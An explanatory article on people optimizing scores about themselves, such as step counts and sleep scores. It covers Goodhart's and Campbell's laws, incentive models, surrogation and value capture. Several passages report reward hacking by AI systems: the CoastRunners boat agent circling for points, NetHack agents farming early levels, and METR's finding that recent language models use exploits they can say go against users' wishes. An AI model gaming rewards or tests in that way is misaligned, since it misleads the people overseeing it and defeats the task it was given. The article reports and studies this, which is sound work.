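# Reward hacking by humans: optimizing for AI-generated scores about oneself

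## What does it mean for people to reward-hack a score about themselves?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, reward hacking is when an AI system raises its measured reward without achieving what the designers wanted the reward to track. People can do something similar with scores about themselves. Fitness watches give wearers a sleep score each morning, employers show staff dashboards of their output, and AI assistants summarize their users' habits. Such a score is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is harder to measure, such as health or good work. A person who looks at the score every day may start working to raise it, which may or may not advance the goal.

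### Reward hacking in AI training

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. People decide what earns the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising machine behaviour, retells a famous case in which that choice went wrong. Researchers trained an AI agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and used the game's score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored about 20 percent more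 on average than human players.

Designers often can't fix this by rewarding only the thing that matters, which here is winning the race. In NetHack, a dungeon game that Dharna and colleagues also discuss, an agent wins so rarely that a reward for winning alone would teach it nothing. Researchers therefore tend to reward the running score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels, killing monsters repeatedly and making little progress toward the end of the game.

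There is a simple formal sign of this kind of failure in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). Write Ĵ for the proxy score and J for performance on the real task, which somebody has to assess independently. The warning sign is a step of training, from t to t+1, at which

Ĵ(t+1) > Ĵ(t) while J(t+1) < J(t).

One sign of reward hacking is that the score goes up while real performance goes down. This does not catch every case, since an exploit can exist from the start, or the score can rise while real performance stays flat. The paper also defines the gap between score and real performance, Ĵ − J, but warns that the subtraction makes sense only when both are on the same scale. This warning is important for scores about people. Health and step count, for example, share no scale, so an observer has to track them separately, and a watch displays only the step count.

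### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and social scientists described the same problem in human institutions decades earlier. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart concluded that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He made the remark at a 1975 conference in Sydney hosted by the Reserve Bank of Australia, which traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to his paper on British monetary management. In a recollection that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls it "a humorous,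 throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Most people now know a different wording, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her article about the spread of auditing in British universities. Applying the idea to universities as well as money supply broadened it, and it has broadened further since. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write that the term "Goodhart's law" now covers so much that its meaning may be ambiguous.

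Campbell's law comes from the evaluation of public programmes. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued in the 1970s that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it should monitor. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem independently and before Goodhart. Goodhart's remark is about a number that stops carrying information, and Campbell makes the stronger claim that the work itself also gets worse.

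His evidence was mostly anecdotal, as he admitted. In a school programme in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to specific test questions. In an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. The contractors corrupted the measurement itself, but the employment office's placements were real, so a better audit of the figures would not have shown that staff were helping the wrong people first.

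### Where a score about oneself comes from

In all of these cases an institution uses a number to steer other people or the economy. A self-metric, by contrast, is a number, rating or category that people see about their own behaviour, body or work. The same person may produce the score, read it and decide what to do about it, sometimes with an employer watching and sometimes with nobody else involved.

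The simplest metrics about oneself are counts, such as steps walked in a day or queries sent to a workplace tool. People can easily see how to raise them, because each step or query adds one to the total.

Composite scores, such as a nightly sleep score or a "readiness" score for the day ahead, combine several measurements into one figure. They are less transparent than simple counts, and a wearer can't simply decide to raise the next day's score. The Garmin watch that clinicians wore for *Identifying Burnout in Pediatric Clinicians Using Wearable Biometric Data* recorded both a daily step total and a sleep score, which draws on sleep duration, estimated sleep stages, movement and physiological signals. The wristband company WHOOP computes its morning Recovery score from resting heart rate, heart rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats), breathing rate and a separate sleep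 score. According to *Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables*, heart rate variability weighs heavily in readiness scores, partly because it changes so much from day to day.

The formula for a score can also change. WHOOP revised its sleep score in April 2025 to include consistency, efficiency and stress, according to *Linking Attainment of Wearable-Derived Sleep and Physical Activity Recommendations with Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*. The same night's sleep could therefore earn a different score before and after the revision.

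A third source of self-metrics is the judgment of an AI model. The model assesses something a person has made or done, for example by rating a photo caption or describing someone's working habits as scattered. There may be no formula for the person to look up, but the model can judge qualities that sensors don't measure, such as whether a message sounds kind, and it can give its reasons in words. AI reflection tools, which use AI to summarise, score or discuss a person's own data or conversations, can produce such judgments.

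The line between composites and AI judgments is blurry. An AI-generated self-metric is one that an AI model infers or judges, and this is true of part of an ordinary sleep score. Sleep laboratories record brain activity, which a watch cannot do. *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* explains that machine-learning algorithms instead estimate the stages of sleep from movement and pulse. A person who tries to get more "deep sleep" on such a device is therefore trying to raise a model's estimate of it. The algorithms agree with laboratory recordings more than 90 percent of the time on whether someone is asleep or awake, but they detect the individual stages with a sensitivity of only about 50 to 86 percent and tend to misclassify wakefulness as light sleep.

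Most of the evidence on how people respond to self-metrics concerns counts and composite scores, and it is uncertain whether it carries over to AI judgments. People may find it harder to optimize for a verdict when they cannot see the rule behind it, but they may also pay more attention to one that is written in fluent sentences and seems to be about them as a person.

### One step target, three responses

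Suppose a woman wants to be healthier, buys a step counter and sets a target of 10,000 steps a day. She can go wrong in three different ways.

One evening she is 800 steps short, so she sits on the sofa and shakes the device until it reaches 10,000. This is gaming, which means knowingly raising a score by acts that do not serve its purpose. She knows she has not walked, but the device detects motion and counts it as steps. Some AI agents similarly exploit a glitch in a simulator that lets them skip the task.

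Or she gives up her weekly swim, because swimming adds nothing to her step count, and goes for a walk instead. This is effort diversion, in which real effort moves from the unmeasured parts of a goal to the measured ones. She really takes every step, so no improvement to the motion sensor would change her choice. It resembles the CoastRunners case, where the agent earned each point within the rules, but the rules rewarded the wrong thing. It is unclear whether the switch harms her. She may come out fitter if the walks are longer than the swims were, but she may also lose benefits of swimming that no tracker records.

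The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the third real-life case in *Value Capture* (2024). A relative of Nguyen's went on a long European holiday with two old friends, hoping for museums, operas and slow dinners. The friends wore Fitbits. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goals. Nguyen mentions no prize or employer. If the friends had come to care about the step count itself, this was goal replacement, in which a person pursues the score even when nobody rewards it. Nguyen's term is value capture, and accounting researchers study a related confusion of measure and goal called surrogation. The story is a single second-hand anecdote, and Nguyen can only guess what the friends were thinking, but suspects they never consciously ranked steps above art or friendship.

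Gaming and effort diversion are behaviors, while goal replacement is a change in what a person wants, so they can occur together or separately. Someone who shakes a tracker to earn an insurance discount may not care about steps at all, and someone who cares only about the count may reach it by honest walking every day. The remedies differ too. A better sensor stops the shaking, a tracker that credits swimming removes one reason to skip it, and ending the discount removes the motive to cheat for it. None of these remedies reverses goal replacement, so none would have got Nguyen's relative to the opera with company.

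Pursuing a number can also be reasonable. "Health" is too vague a goal to act on directly, so a specific target such as 10,000 steps a day can help. Nguyen describes a sensible approach in which a person follows the target for a few months, then keeps, changes or drops it depending on whether their body feels better and their life is happier. On a given day, this person may look the same as someone whose goal has shifted from health to the step count.

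### Where the comparison with AI training holds

Reward hacking by people and by AI systems has the same basic structure: a goal, a proxy for it, and repeated pressure to adjust behaviour toward whatever raises the proxy. The reason for having a proxy is also similar. Winning at NetHack is too rare to train on, and health improves too slowly to reward anyone on the day they make the effort, so in both cases somebody substitutes a number that changes quickly. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, explain the problem in AI with the example of a student who gets good grades by memorising test answers without understanding the material.

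People are probably slower than AI models in training to find exploits, and less thorough in using them. A training run can try a task millions of times and reinforce whatever scores well, while a person whose walking is scored gets one total a day. What she does also depends on hunger, other commitments, her friends and how bored she is of the route.

People can also notice when they are reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues point out that a human playing CoastRunners has a hierarchy of goals and understands that the targets matter less than the race. The contrast with machines used to be clearer. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, observes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the CoastRunners agent had no way of knowing it was doing anything wrong, whereas newer language models can often say that an exploit goes against the user's wishes and then use it anyway.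 The human testers who tried METR's tasks had a cash incentive to score well but almost never cheated in the way the models did. METR notes that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and on rare occasions used them.

The models in the same report received no reward for their scores in these tests, and METR explains their behavior as a habit carried over from training. The friends on holiday look rather similar. But a person can keep a habit after the reward ends without caring about the score, so persistence alone is weak evidence that their goals have changed.

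A person can object to a score or take off the watch that produces it, which an agent in training cannot do. How much this helps depends on who else sees the score. An employee whose manager reads the same dashboard is much less free to ignore it than a hobby runner.

The comparison is weakest when a person endorses the new goal. In AI training, what counts as a hack depends on what the designers intended. With a step counter, the walker is in effect both designer and agent, and she is entitled to change her mind. Many people buy trackers because they want the number to motivate them. Nguyen accepts this but still sees a loss, since a person who adopts a ready-made target gives up the work of fitting it to their own life. But if the walker says, after some thought, that she now likes hitting 10,000 steps for its own sake, it is hard to say what she has hacked. A researcher could judge her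 by the reasons she gave when she bought the device, by her fitness, or by what she says today, and may reach a different conclusion with each.

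## Why does pursuing a score draw effort away from its purpose?

A walker who drops her weekly swim because it adds no steps to her fitness tracker may care about her health as much as ever. Her time is limited, and the tracker counts only some of the ways she could spend it. Well before fitness trackers existed, economists explained how this draws effort toward whatever is measured, using models of how employers should pay their staff.

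### When only part of the job counts

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output and pay for it. Earlier models mostly treated a job as a single task, so a larger reward led to more effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled a worker with several tasks that compete for the same time and attention. Rewarding one task still makes people work harder at it, but it also draws their attention away from the others.

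Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills and leave out curiosity, creative thinking, and much of speaking and writing. Teachers who want the bonus will spend more of each lesson on basic skills and less on the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who passed test answers to her geography classes to improve her own rating, but their argument also applies to teachers who don't cheat.

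Suppose the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all. The best reward per unit of effort on the measured task is then

α = B₁ − d·B₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If an extra hour of test drill is worth 10 but displaces half an hour of discussion worth 30 an hour, the formula gives −5, so the school should discourage drill even though it has some value. But if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking skills, d is negative and the reward should be larger than B₁.

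Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case is a home renovation. The homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure care or courtesy, and a job done with no care at all is worth nothing to her. The builder likes working up to a point, so for a flat fee he works a reasonable number of hours and splits them however she asks. If she adds a small bonus for speed, only the hours he spends on speed earn him more, so he spends them all on speed and the job becomes worthless to her. The best contract is therefore a flat fee with no bonus.

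This result assumes that the builder has no preference of his own between the two kinds of work. Most people have one, so a small reward shifts their effort only a little. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, summarises the standard result of this literature as a milder, general rule that the worse a measure reflects the goal, the weaker the incentives attached to it should be. This rule fits the finding of Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, that halving a company's monthly quota of AI queries mainly removed repeated or off-task ones.

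### Ten hours and two kinds of work

An invented example shows how the damage grows with the pressure to score well. A person has 10 hours in a week to split between m hours of measured work and u hours of unmeasured work. Both matter equally and have diminishing returns, so the true value of the week is V = √m + √u. The score counts only the measured work, so S = √m.

Someone who cares only about true value splits the time evenly, which gives V = 4.47. Now suppose she also gives the score some weight w, and so maximises V + wS. At her best split, one more minute must be worth the same to her in either kind of work:

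(1 + w) / (2√m) = 1 / (2√u), which gives m/u = (1 + w)².

| Weight on the score | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | True value V | Change in V | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.47 | | |
| w = 0.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.47 | −0.1% | +5% |
| w = 1 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 4.24 | −5% | +26% |
| w = 3 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 3.83 | −14% | +37% |
| Only the score counts | 10.0 | 0.0 | 3.16 | −29% | +41% |

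Mild pressure barely lowers true value because, near the even split, an hour of measured work adds about as much as an hour of unmeasured work. Heavy pressure lowers it much more because it takes away the last hours of unmeasured work, which are the most valuable. The score also rises less and less as pressure grows. Between w = 1 and the bottom row, the score rises by another 12 percent while true value falls by 25 percent. Someone who sees only the score would think every row was an improvement on the one above.

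The example holds total time fixed at 10 hours, but a score may also get people to put in more hours. At the w = 1 split, a person who puts in 11.1 hours instead of 10 produces as much true value as she did before. If she cares only about the score, she needs 20 hours to produce the same value. A step counter that gets an inactive person to walk more could therefore do her good even if it also leads her to swim less, as long as the extra hours don't come from something more important.

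The weight w can come from sources such as a bonus, a manager who reads the dashboard, or the person's own liking for the number. Goal replacement then means that w stays above zero after every outside reward is gone.

The weight w that a person gives the score is harder to observe than to define. Someone who works 8 measured hours (m) and 2 unmeasured hours (u) may have w = 1. Or she may give the score no weight and believe that measured work matters twice as much, since maximising 2√m + √u produces the same split. We can't tell which is true from her timesheet.

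### Gaming and real improvement

In the 10-hour example, every measured hour is honest work. Computer scientists have studied the case where people can also raise a score without doing anything useful. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that pupils' success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in their parents' home. A school could use this to choose among applicants, until parents hear about it and buy books that nobody reads.

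Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and Contestant then decides whether to change his own details. Acceptance is worth +1 to him and rejection −1, and changing his details subtracts from that payoff, so he does it only if it subtracts less than 2.

Suppose the school wants families that own at least 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.05 on this scale. A family will buy up to 39 books to get in, so a cutoff of 100 admits everyone who starts with 61 or more. The school can fix this by raising the cutoff to 139, which is worth reaching only for families that start with at least 100. It then admits only the families it wants, but a family that starts with 100 books has to buy 39 more.

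In the game, every change counts as gaming, because Jury wants to judge people as they were before they responded. Even if a child reads the new books and learns from them, the change still counts as an error. Jury's aim is usually the wrong one for a score about oneself, since people buy fitness trackers to change.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask which scoring rules lead people to improve. In their model, a person has a fixed amount of effort, and the evaluator sees only the results. Their example is a student whose grade combines a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark.

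Say an hour of studying adds 2 points to each of a student's two marks, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark only and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the other mark only. If only one mark counted, dishonesty would raise the grade faster than studying. But raising both marks as much as an hour of studying does would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. A teacher can therefore make studying the best choice by balancing the weights of the two marks. If marks add up in proportion to effort, any scheme that puts between a third and two thirds of the grade on the test will work. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, 48 minutes of them in total would replace an hour of studying, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could get the student to study.

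Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that every reasonable scoring rule fails if people can replace the desired effort with something else that produces the same results in less time. Otherwise, a simple weighted sum of the results is enough to encourage that effort. For a fitness tracker, this suggests pairing steps with a measure such as heart rate. Shaking the device can raise the step count, but brisk walking also raises heart rate.

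The theorem assumes that people respond rationally and that the evaluator knows how effort turns into results. People scored by an AI model often don't know the scoring rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to people who only partly understand it. Hiding the rule gives weak protection, according to both Hardt and colleagues and Kleinberg and Raghavan, because people can work it out from the decisions it produces. Someone who gets a new score every morning has many chances to do this.

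The difference between gaming and improvement depends on cause and effect. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define improvement as a response that raises the quality the score stands for, and gaming as a response that raises only the score. They imagine a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule encourages improvement. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, applicants who contribute because of the rule improve only their applications. The company would see the same correlation between contributing and skill in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove that reliably designing scores that encourage improvement requires solving the problem of what causes what.

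A score that measures only a consequence of the goal can still work if the easiest way to change that consequence is to achieve the goal itself. A lower resting heart rate does little to make a person fit, but for most healthy people, regular exercise is a more practical way to lower it than any trick.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures known as Goodhart's law into four kinds, according to what breaks the link between the measure and the goal.

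Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A woman looks up her best sleep score of the year, 20 points above her average, and copies everything she did that day. Part of the 20 points was luck or sensor error. If true sleep quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, she should expect only about 10 of those points to reflect better sleep. This affects every imperfect measure, but it is fairly harmless, since nights with higher scores are still better on average.

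Extremal Goodhart occurs when people push a measure beyond the range in which it used to work. Among people who walk between 3,000 and 10,000 steps a day, more steps may well be associated with better health, but that is little evidence that a man with a sore knee would benefit from forcing himself to walk 40,000.

In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing what it reflected. An office worker notices that her most effective colleagues answer email within minutes, so she starts to do the same. But they were quick because they had their work under control, and constantly checking email only interrupts her work.

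Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different aims. In the usual example, a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant write the breeder's new goal as his old goal plus the authorities' metric, which has the form V + wS with w = 1.

A person who tracks herself in private has no such opponent, unless we count her own attempts to cheat, such as shaking her step counter. The other three kinds of Goodhart effect can mislead her even when she is sincere. Once an employer or an insurer uses the score, adversarial Goodhart becomes possible too.

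### When a proxy does no harm

Whether a proxy does harm depends partly on what it is compared with. In the 10-hour example, a person who cares only about the score still produces a value of 3.16, which is much better than doing nothing but much worse than 4.47. Braganza pictures the proxy and the goal as two directions with an angle between them. Someone who pursues only the proxy still makes some progress toward the goal if the angle is under 90 degrees, but moves away from it if the angle is larger.

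The size of the measurement errors also matters, especially the rare large ones. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treat a score as the goal plus an error. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, selecting higher and higher scores keeps raising the goal, a case they call benign. The correlation between score and goal among the top scorers still shrinks toward zero, so a weak correlation at the top does not by itself indicate harm.

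When very large errors are more common than very large achievements, the highest scores come mostly from error, and the outcome can be much worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors also tend to go with low values of the goal, and selecting ever higher scores drives the goal toward its minimum. A step counter that is off by a few hundred steps is close to the benign case. But if its owner can clip it to a dog, a 50,000-step day reflects the dog's activity more than the owner's. These results describe selecting high scores, though, and a person who changes her habits to raise a score may also change the pattern of errors.

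It also helps if the person pursuing the score isn't too good at it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper about AI agents, argues that an imperfect proxy can improve on current performance if the agent's abilities are limited enough, but that a sufficiently capable agent with the same proxy causes a catastrophe. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' law". People with step counters are limited too, with little time and few exploits to choose from, which may be why many of them get on well with crude targets.

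None of these conditions can be checked by studying only people who ignore the score. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a proxy needs to be validated under the pressure it will face. A sleep score may track sleep well in volunteers who never see it, but less well in people who have spent a month trying to raise it.

### Why these models can't explain a change of goals

The models of pay and scoring treat people's preferences as fixed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher has fixed tastes about work, Kleinberg and Raghavan's student wants a high grade throughout, and Braganza's simulated people each have a fixed level of concern for the shared goal. These models can explain why someone shakes a step counter or stops swimming while steps earn a reward, but they predict that the person will go back to swimming once the reward ends.

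A group can also shift toward pursuing a score without anyone's values changing. In Braganza's simulation, people with low scores sometimes drop out, and newcomers who copy the habits of high scorers take their place. Over time, habits that raise scores become more common, although concern for the real goal can limit this shift. A workplace full of people who chase a metric therefore does not by itself show that any of them has come to value it.

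The 10-hour example fits the Fitbit wearers in Nguyen's story only if they have a positive w from the start, and it cannot explain where that w came from. Whether seeing a score every day can itself raise w is a question for psychology, and accounting researchers have begun to test something close to it in experiments on surrogation.

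## How does a measure come to replace the goal in a person's own mind?

Surrogation, in which a manager treats a measure as if it were the thing it represents, is mainly a mistake in thinking, whereas value capture, as Nguyen describes it, changes what guides a person's choices. A manager who has confused survey scores with customer satisfaction may correct himself once somebody points out the difference. But the holidaymakers with the Fitbits might agree that steps aren't everything and still skip the opera for the sake of their step counts.

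### Experiments on surrogation

The accounting theorist Yuji Ijiri wrote in 1975 that a measurement is only a "surrogate", useful for what it conveys about something else. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) called the habit of forgetting this "surrogation". They explained it by attribute substitution, a psychological theory that people faced with a hard question answer an easier one instead. A woman who wonders how healthy her week was might look at her step total and feel she has her answer.

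Choi and colleagues predicted that managers would make this substitution more often when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. Both of their experiments supported the prediction. One possible reason is that when a goal has several measures, people are less able to treat any one number as the goal itself.

Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, used a task in which a measure conflicted with a wider goal. Eighty online workers played the general manager of a city water plant that wanted to cut costs by changing its treatment chemicals. A consultant offered nine options, and the ones that saved more money lowered water quality more. All nine kept the water within the acceptable range, but the instructions warned that poorer water could seriously affect residents who were very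 old, very young or in bad health.

Half the participants received a fixed $5. The others received 20 percent of the plant's savings, paid at $1 for every 100,000 units of play currency they saved. The average choice was 4.56 in the fixed-pay group and 6.98 in the bonus group, a large gap of about one standard deviation. Akinyele also told half the participants that the city council was rigid and would disregard the consultant's warnings, and told the rest that it was flexible and would consider them. The average choice was 6.03 with the rigid council and 5.58 with the flexible one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

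Akinyele counts the higher choices under the bonus as surrogation. But a participant could understand that savings are not the same as safety and still pick a high option because it paid more. The economists' models predict this without any confusion or change of goals. A preference for high savings that continued after the bonus ended would be better evidence of replacement. The comparison between one measure and several is open to a similar doubt, to the extent that participants expected their choices to affect their pay. Someone who only wants more money will also attend to more measures when more of them affect pay.

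Researchers disagree about whether surrogation has to be a mistake. Akinyele allows for a conscious form, in which managers care only about the metric, and gives the example of lecturers who raise grades late in the semester to get better student evaluations. Those lecturers know what they are doing, so this is gaming. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making*, an article based on an interview with surrogation researchers, calls surrogation an unconscious bias. Yet its most famous example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which pursued a target for accounts per customer and ended up with 3.5 million unauthorised accounts. Staff who opened accounts that no customer wanted probably knew what they were doing. If anyone surrogated, it was more likely the managers who took the rising count as a sign of good customer relationships.

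### What makes surrogation less likely

People seem less likely to let a measure replace a goal when they helped choose the goal. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) reports this effect among managers who took part in selecting a company's strategy. According to Akinyele's summary, deliberating about the strategy without selecting it did not reliably help. Someone who decides she wants to sleep better and then looks for a way to measure it may also find it easier to keep the goal and the score separate than someone who finds a sleep score on a new watch. This is a guess, though, because the experiment concerned company strategy.

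In *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), the accounting researchers Mandy Cheng, Linda Chang and Kelly Wang tested whether letting managers revise their measures reduces surrogation. They varied whether the measurement system was flexible and how fast the business environment was changing, and looked at decisions about investing in new products. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the environment was changing quickly and when choosing one investment meant giving up another.

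In UNSW BusinessThink, the researchers give the example of a car maker that measures innovation by counting the new features in each model. Under a flexible system, a manager who notices that customers now want better after-sales service can add a measure for it. The researchers think this flexibility works because asking whether a measure still fits reminds people that the measure and the strategy are different. If they are right, letting people change measures may do little good when nothing prompts them to reconsider those measures.

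Having to explain a decision may have a similar effect. An experiment by Jeremiah Bentley, published in 2019, studied people who could raise a measure of performance without performing better, as when a help desk closes more tickets per shift but solves fewer problems. *Let Me Explain!*, in Strategic Finance, reports that asking people to explain their choices in writing alongside the numbers reduced this kind of distortion.

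In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity while people considered phrases about measures and phrases about strategic objectives. Regions that respond more strongly to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more strongly to the phrases about measures, which fits the idea that a measure is easier to grasp than the goal behind it. Participants with more brain activity and longer response times surrogated less. Black and colleagues take this as support for the view that thinking harder can reduce surrogation, but the link is only a correlation. People who already see the difference between a measure and a strategy may take longer because they have more to consider.

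The main weakness of this literature for understanding scores about oneself is that participants briefly play a role and pursue an imaginary company's goal. In Akinyele's experiment, for example, participants did not have to drink the water. The results show that pay and the design of a measurement system can shift people's choices within one sitting, and similar tasks might test whether someone has begun to confuse a score with its purpose. But the results do not show whether the preference lasts, or whether it develops when people measure themselves without being paid. Jordan Etkin's experiments on everyday activities come closer to that situation.

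### Value capture

Nguyen is concerned with changes that can last for years. He defines value capture by three conditions. First, a person or group has values in some area of life, and these are rich and subtle or still forming. Second, they encounter an explicit version of those values in their surroundings, typically simplified, standardised or quantified. Third, this version comes to dominate their reasoning in that area, and they use it without adapting it.

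The word "dominate" rules out many ordinary uses of numbers. Someone who wants to work on immigration reform might check law school rankings because a prestigious degree would give her influence. If she would accept a lower-ranked school that teaches activism well, the ranking is only one of her considerations, and her case is not value capture.

A metric can change how a person applies their values without changing how they describe them. Nguyen calls this application capture. His example is an academic who would still say he cares about truth and understanding, but who judges each of his articles by its citations and the rank of the journal, and then writes more articles like the successful ones. A questionnaire about values would probably not detect this, even if people answered sincerely.

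Nguyen's main case is the law school rankings in *US News & World Report*, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied in *Engines of Anxiety*. Before the rankings, applicants had to choose among schools with different missions, such as corporate law, academic research or service to poor communities, which pushed them to ask what they wanted from a legal career. Espeland and Sauder found from online discussions among applicants that most came to choose mainly by rank. Many schools also gave up their distinctive missions, but Nguyen accepts that administrators may have had little choice, since schools that fell in the rankings quickly lost donations and applicants.

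Incentives could also explain some of the applicants' behavior, because employers read the same rankings. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a clearer example because no concrete reward depended on a country's position. Its makers prominently warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification, but governments became intensely interested in their positions anyway.

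Nguyen concludes from this kind of evidence that value capture is quite common. However, the studies he cites are histories and ethnographies of institutions, which make the mechanism believable but don't let us estimate how many people with a step counter will come to care more about steps than about health.

### Why clear numbers win

Part of Nguyen's explanation is that numbers are easy to take in. Psychologists have found that people more readily believe a claim that is familiar or printed in a clear font, though neither makes it true. Nguyen suggests that the clarity of numbers has a similar effect. An applicant may have only a vague feeling that she would fit in at a school, but she understands its rank of 14th at once, so she may trust the rank more than she should. The research on familiarity and fonts is well established, but extending it to people's values is Nguyen's own conjecture.

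Clear goals are also enjoyable. A player in a game knows what she is trying to do and how well she is doing it, which is rare in the rest of life. Someone who adopts a step count as her standard of fitness gets some of the same pleasure every day, but only if she accepts the number as the measure of how well she is doing. If she keeps asking whether the steps are doing her any good, she becomes uncertain again.

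Numbers also need little explanation in public. It can be hard to tell a colleague why an afternoon of climbing was so satisfying, but anyone can understand 12,000 steps. Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who describes how units of land changed as government became more centralised. The hide, an old English unit, was the amount of land that would support an average family, so a hide in a fertile valley covered less ground than one in poor country. Only people with local knowledge could judge it. An acre is less informative about what a family could live on, but a distant official can use it anywhere. Numbers are easy to pass on partly because they leave out local detail, so how easily people understand a number is a poor guide to how much it reveals.

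### What people lose when they adopt a ready-made value

Nguyen's case against value capture starts from the idea, which he draws from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, that people find goals that suit them by living with a goal for a while and noticing how life goes. They can judge the fit by whether they feel interested and engaged or feel boredom and dread. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of moving up the difficulty scale, and it made him miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as he could, and his climbing trips left him happy and restored.

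Nguyen argues that because people differ in temperament and circumstances, goals they have adjusted for themselves will usually serve them better than goals they have not. But an institution needs its metrics to mean the same thing everywhere so that it can add up and compare the results. A Fitbit wearer, for example, cannot change how it counts steps. Nguyen compares this to the licence agreement on a new phone, which the owner can accept or refuse but cannot edit. A person who adopts such a metric as her own value therefore stops adjusting her goal, and is likely to end up with one that fits her less well.

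This is why Nguyen calls value capture a form of outsourcing. A company that buys standard parts gets them quickly and knows they will fit with everyone else's, but it gives up control over the details. Someone who takes on a ready-made value makes the same trade, even if nobody has tricked or pressured her. Nguyen leaves open whether losing control over one's values is also bad in itself. An early version of his paper relied on the claim that it is, but he abandoned the argument because it could not account for how much even independent people owe their values to others.

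The argument establishes a drawback, but the benefits of a common target may outweigh it. Nguyen defends common targets where many people have to cooperate, as in vaccination campaigns or cuts to carbon emissions. He finds it much harder to see what anyone gains when everybody pursues the same definition of fitness.

Nguyen attributes badly fitting values partly to the need for one measure to work for a great many people, and partly to the fact that the measure comes from outside. AI-generated self-metrics could weaken the first reason, because a model can apply a different standard to each person. But the standard would still come from outside, and unless the user can change it when it suits her badly, she is accepting what someone else has set for her.

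Nguyen's book *The Score: How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game* appeared in January 2026. In a podcast interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says value capture can happen "near a technology or an institution". His 2024 definition referred only to a larger context, often an institutional one, although his opening example was already the Fitbit. The idea is otherwise the same, but the newer wording more clearly covers a watch that someone wears without a school or employer asking them to.

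### When people choose the target on purpose

For people who buy a tracker to motivate themselves, a rigid target is a commitment device, a way to hold their future selves to a plan. Calling this a loss of control seems odd, since the target helps them do what they had already decided to do.

Nguyen replies that consenting to a measure does not make it fit the person any better. Someone who reviews her step target every few months is not captured in any case, because she still judges the target by her own values.

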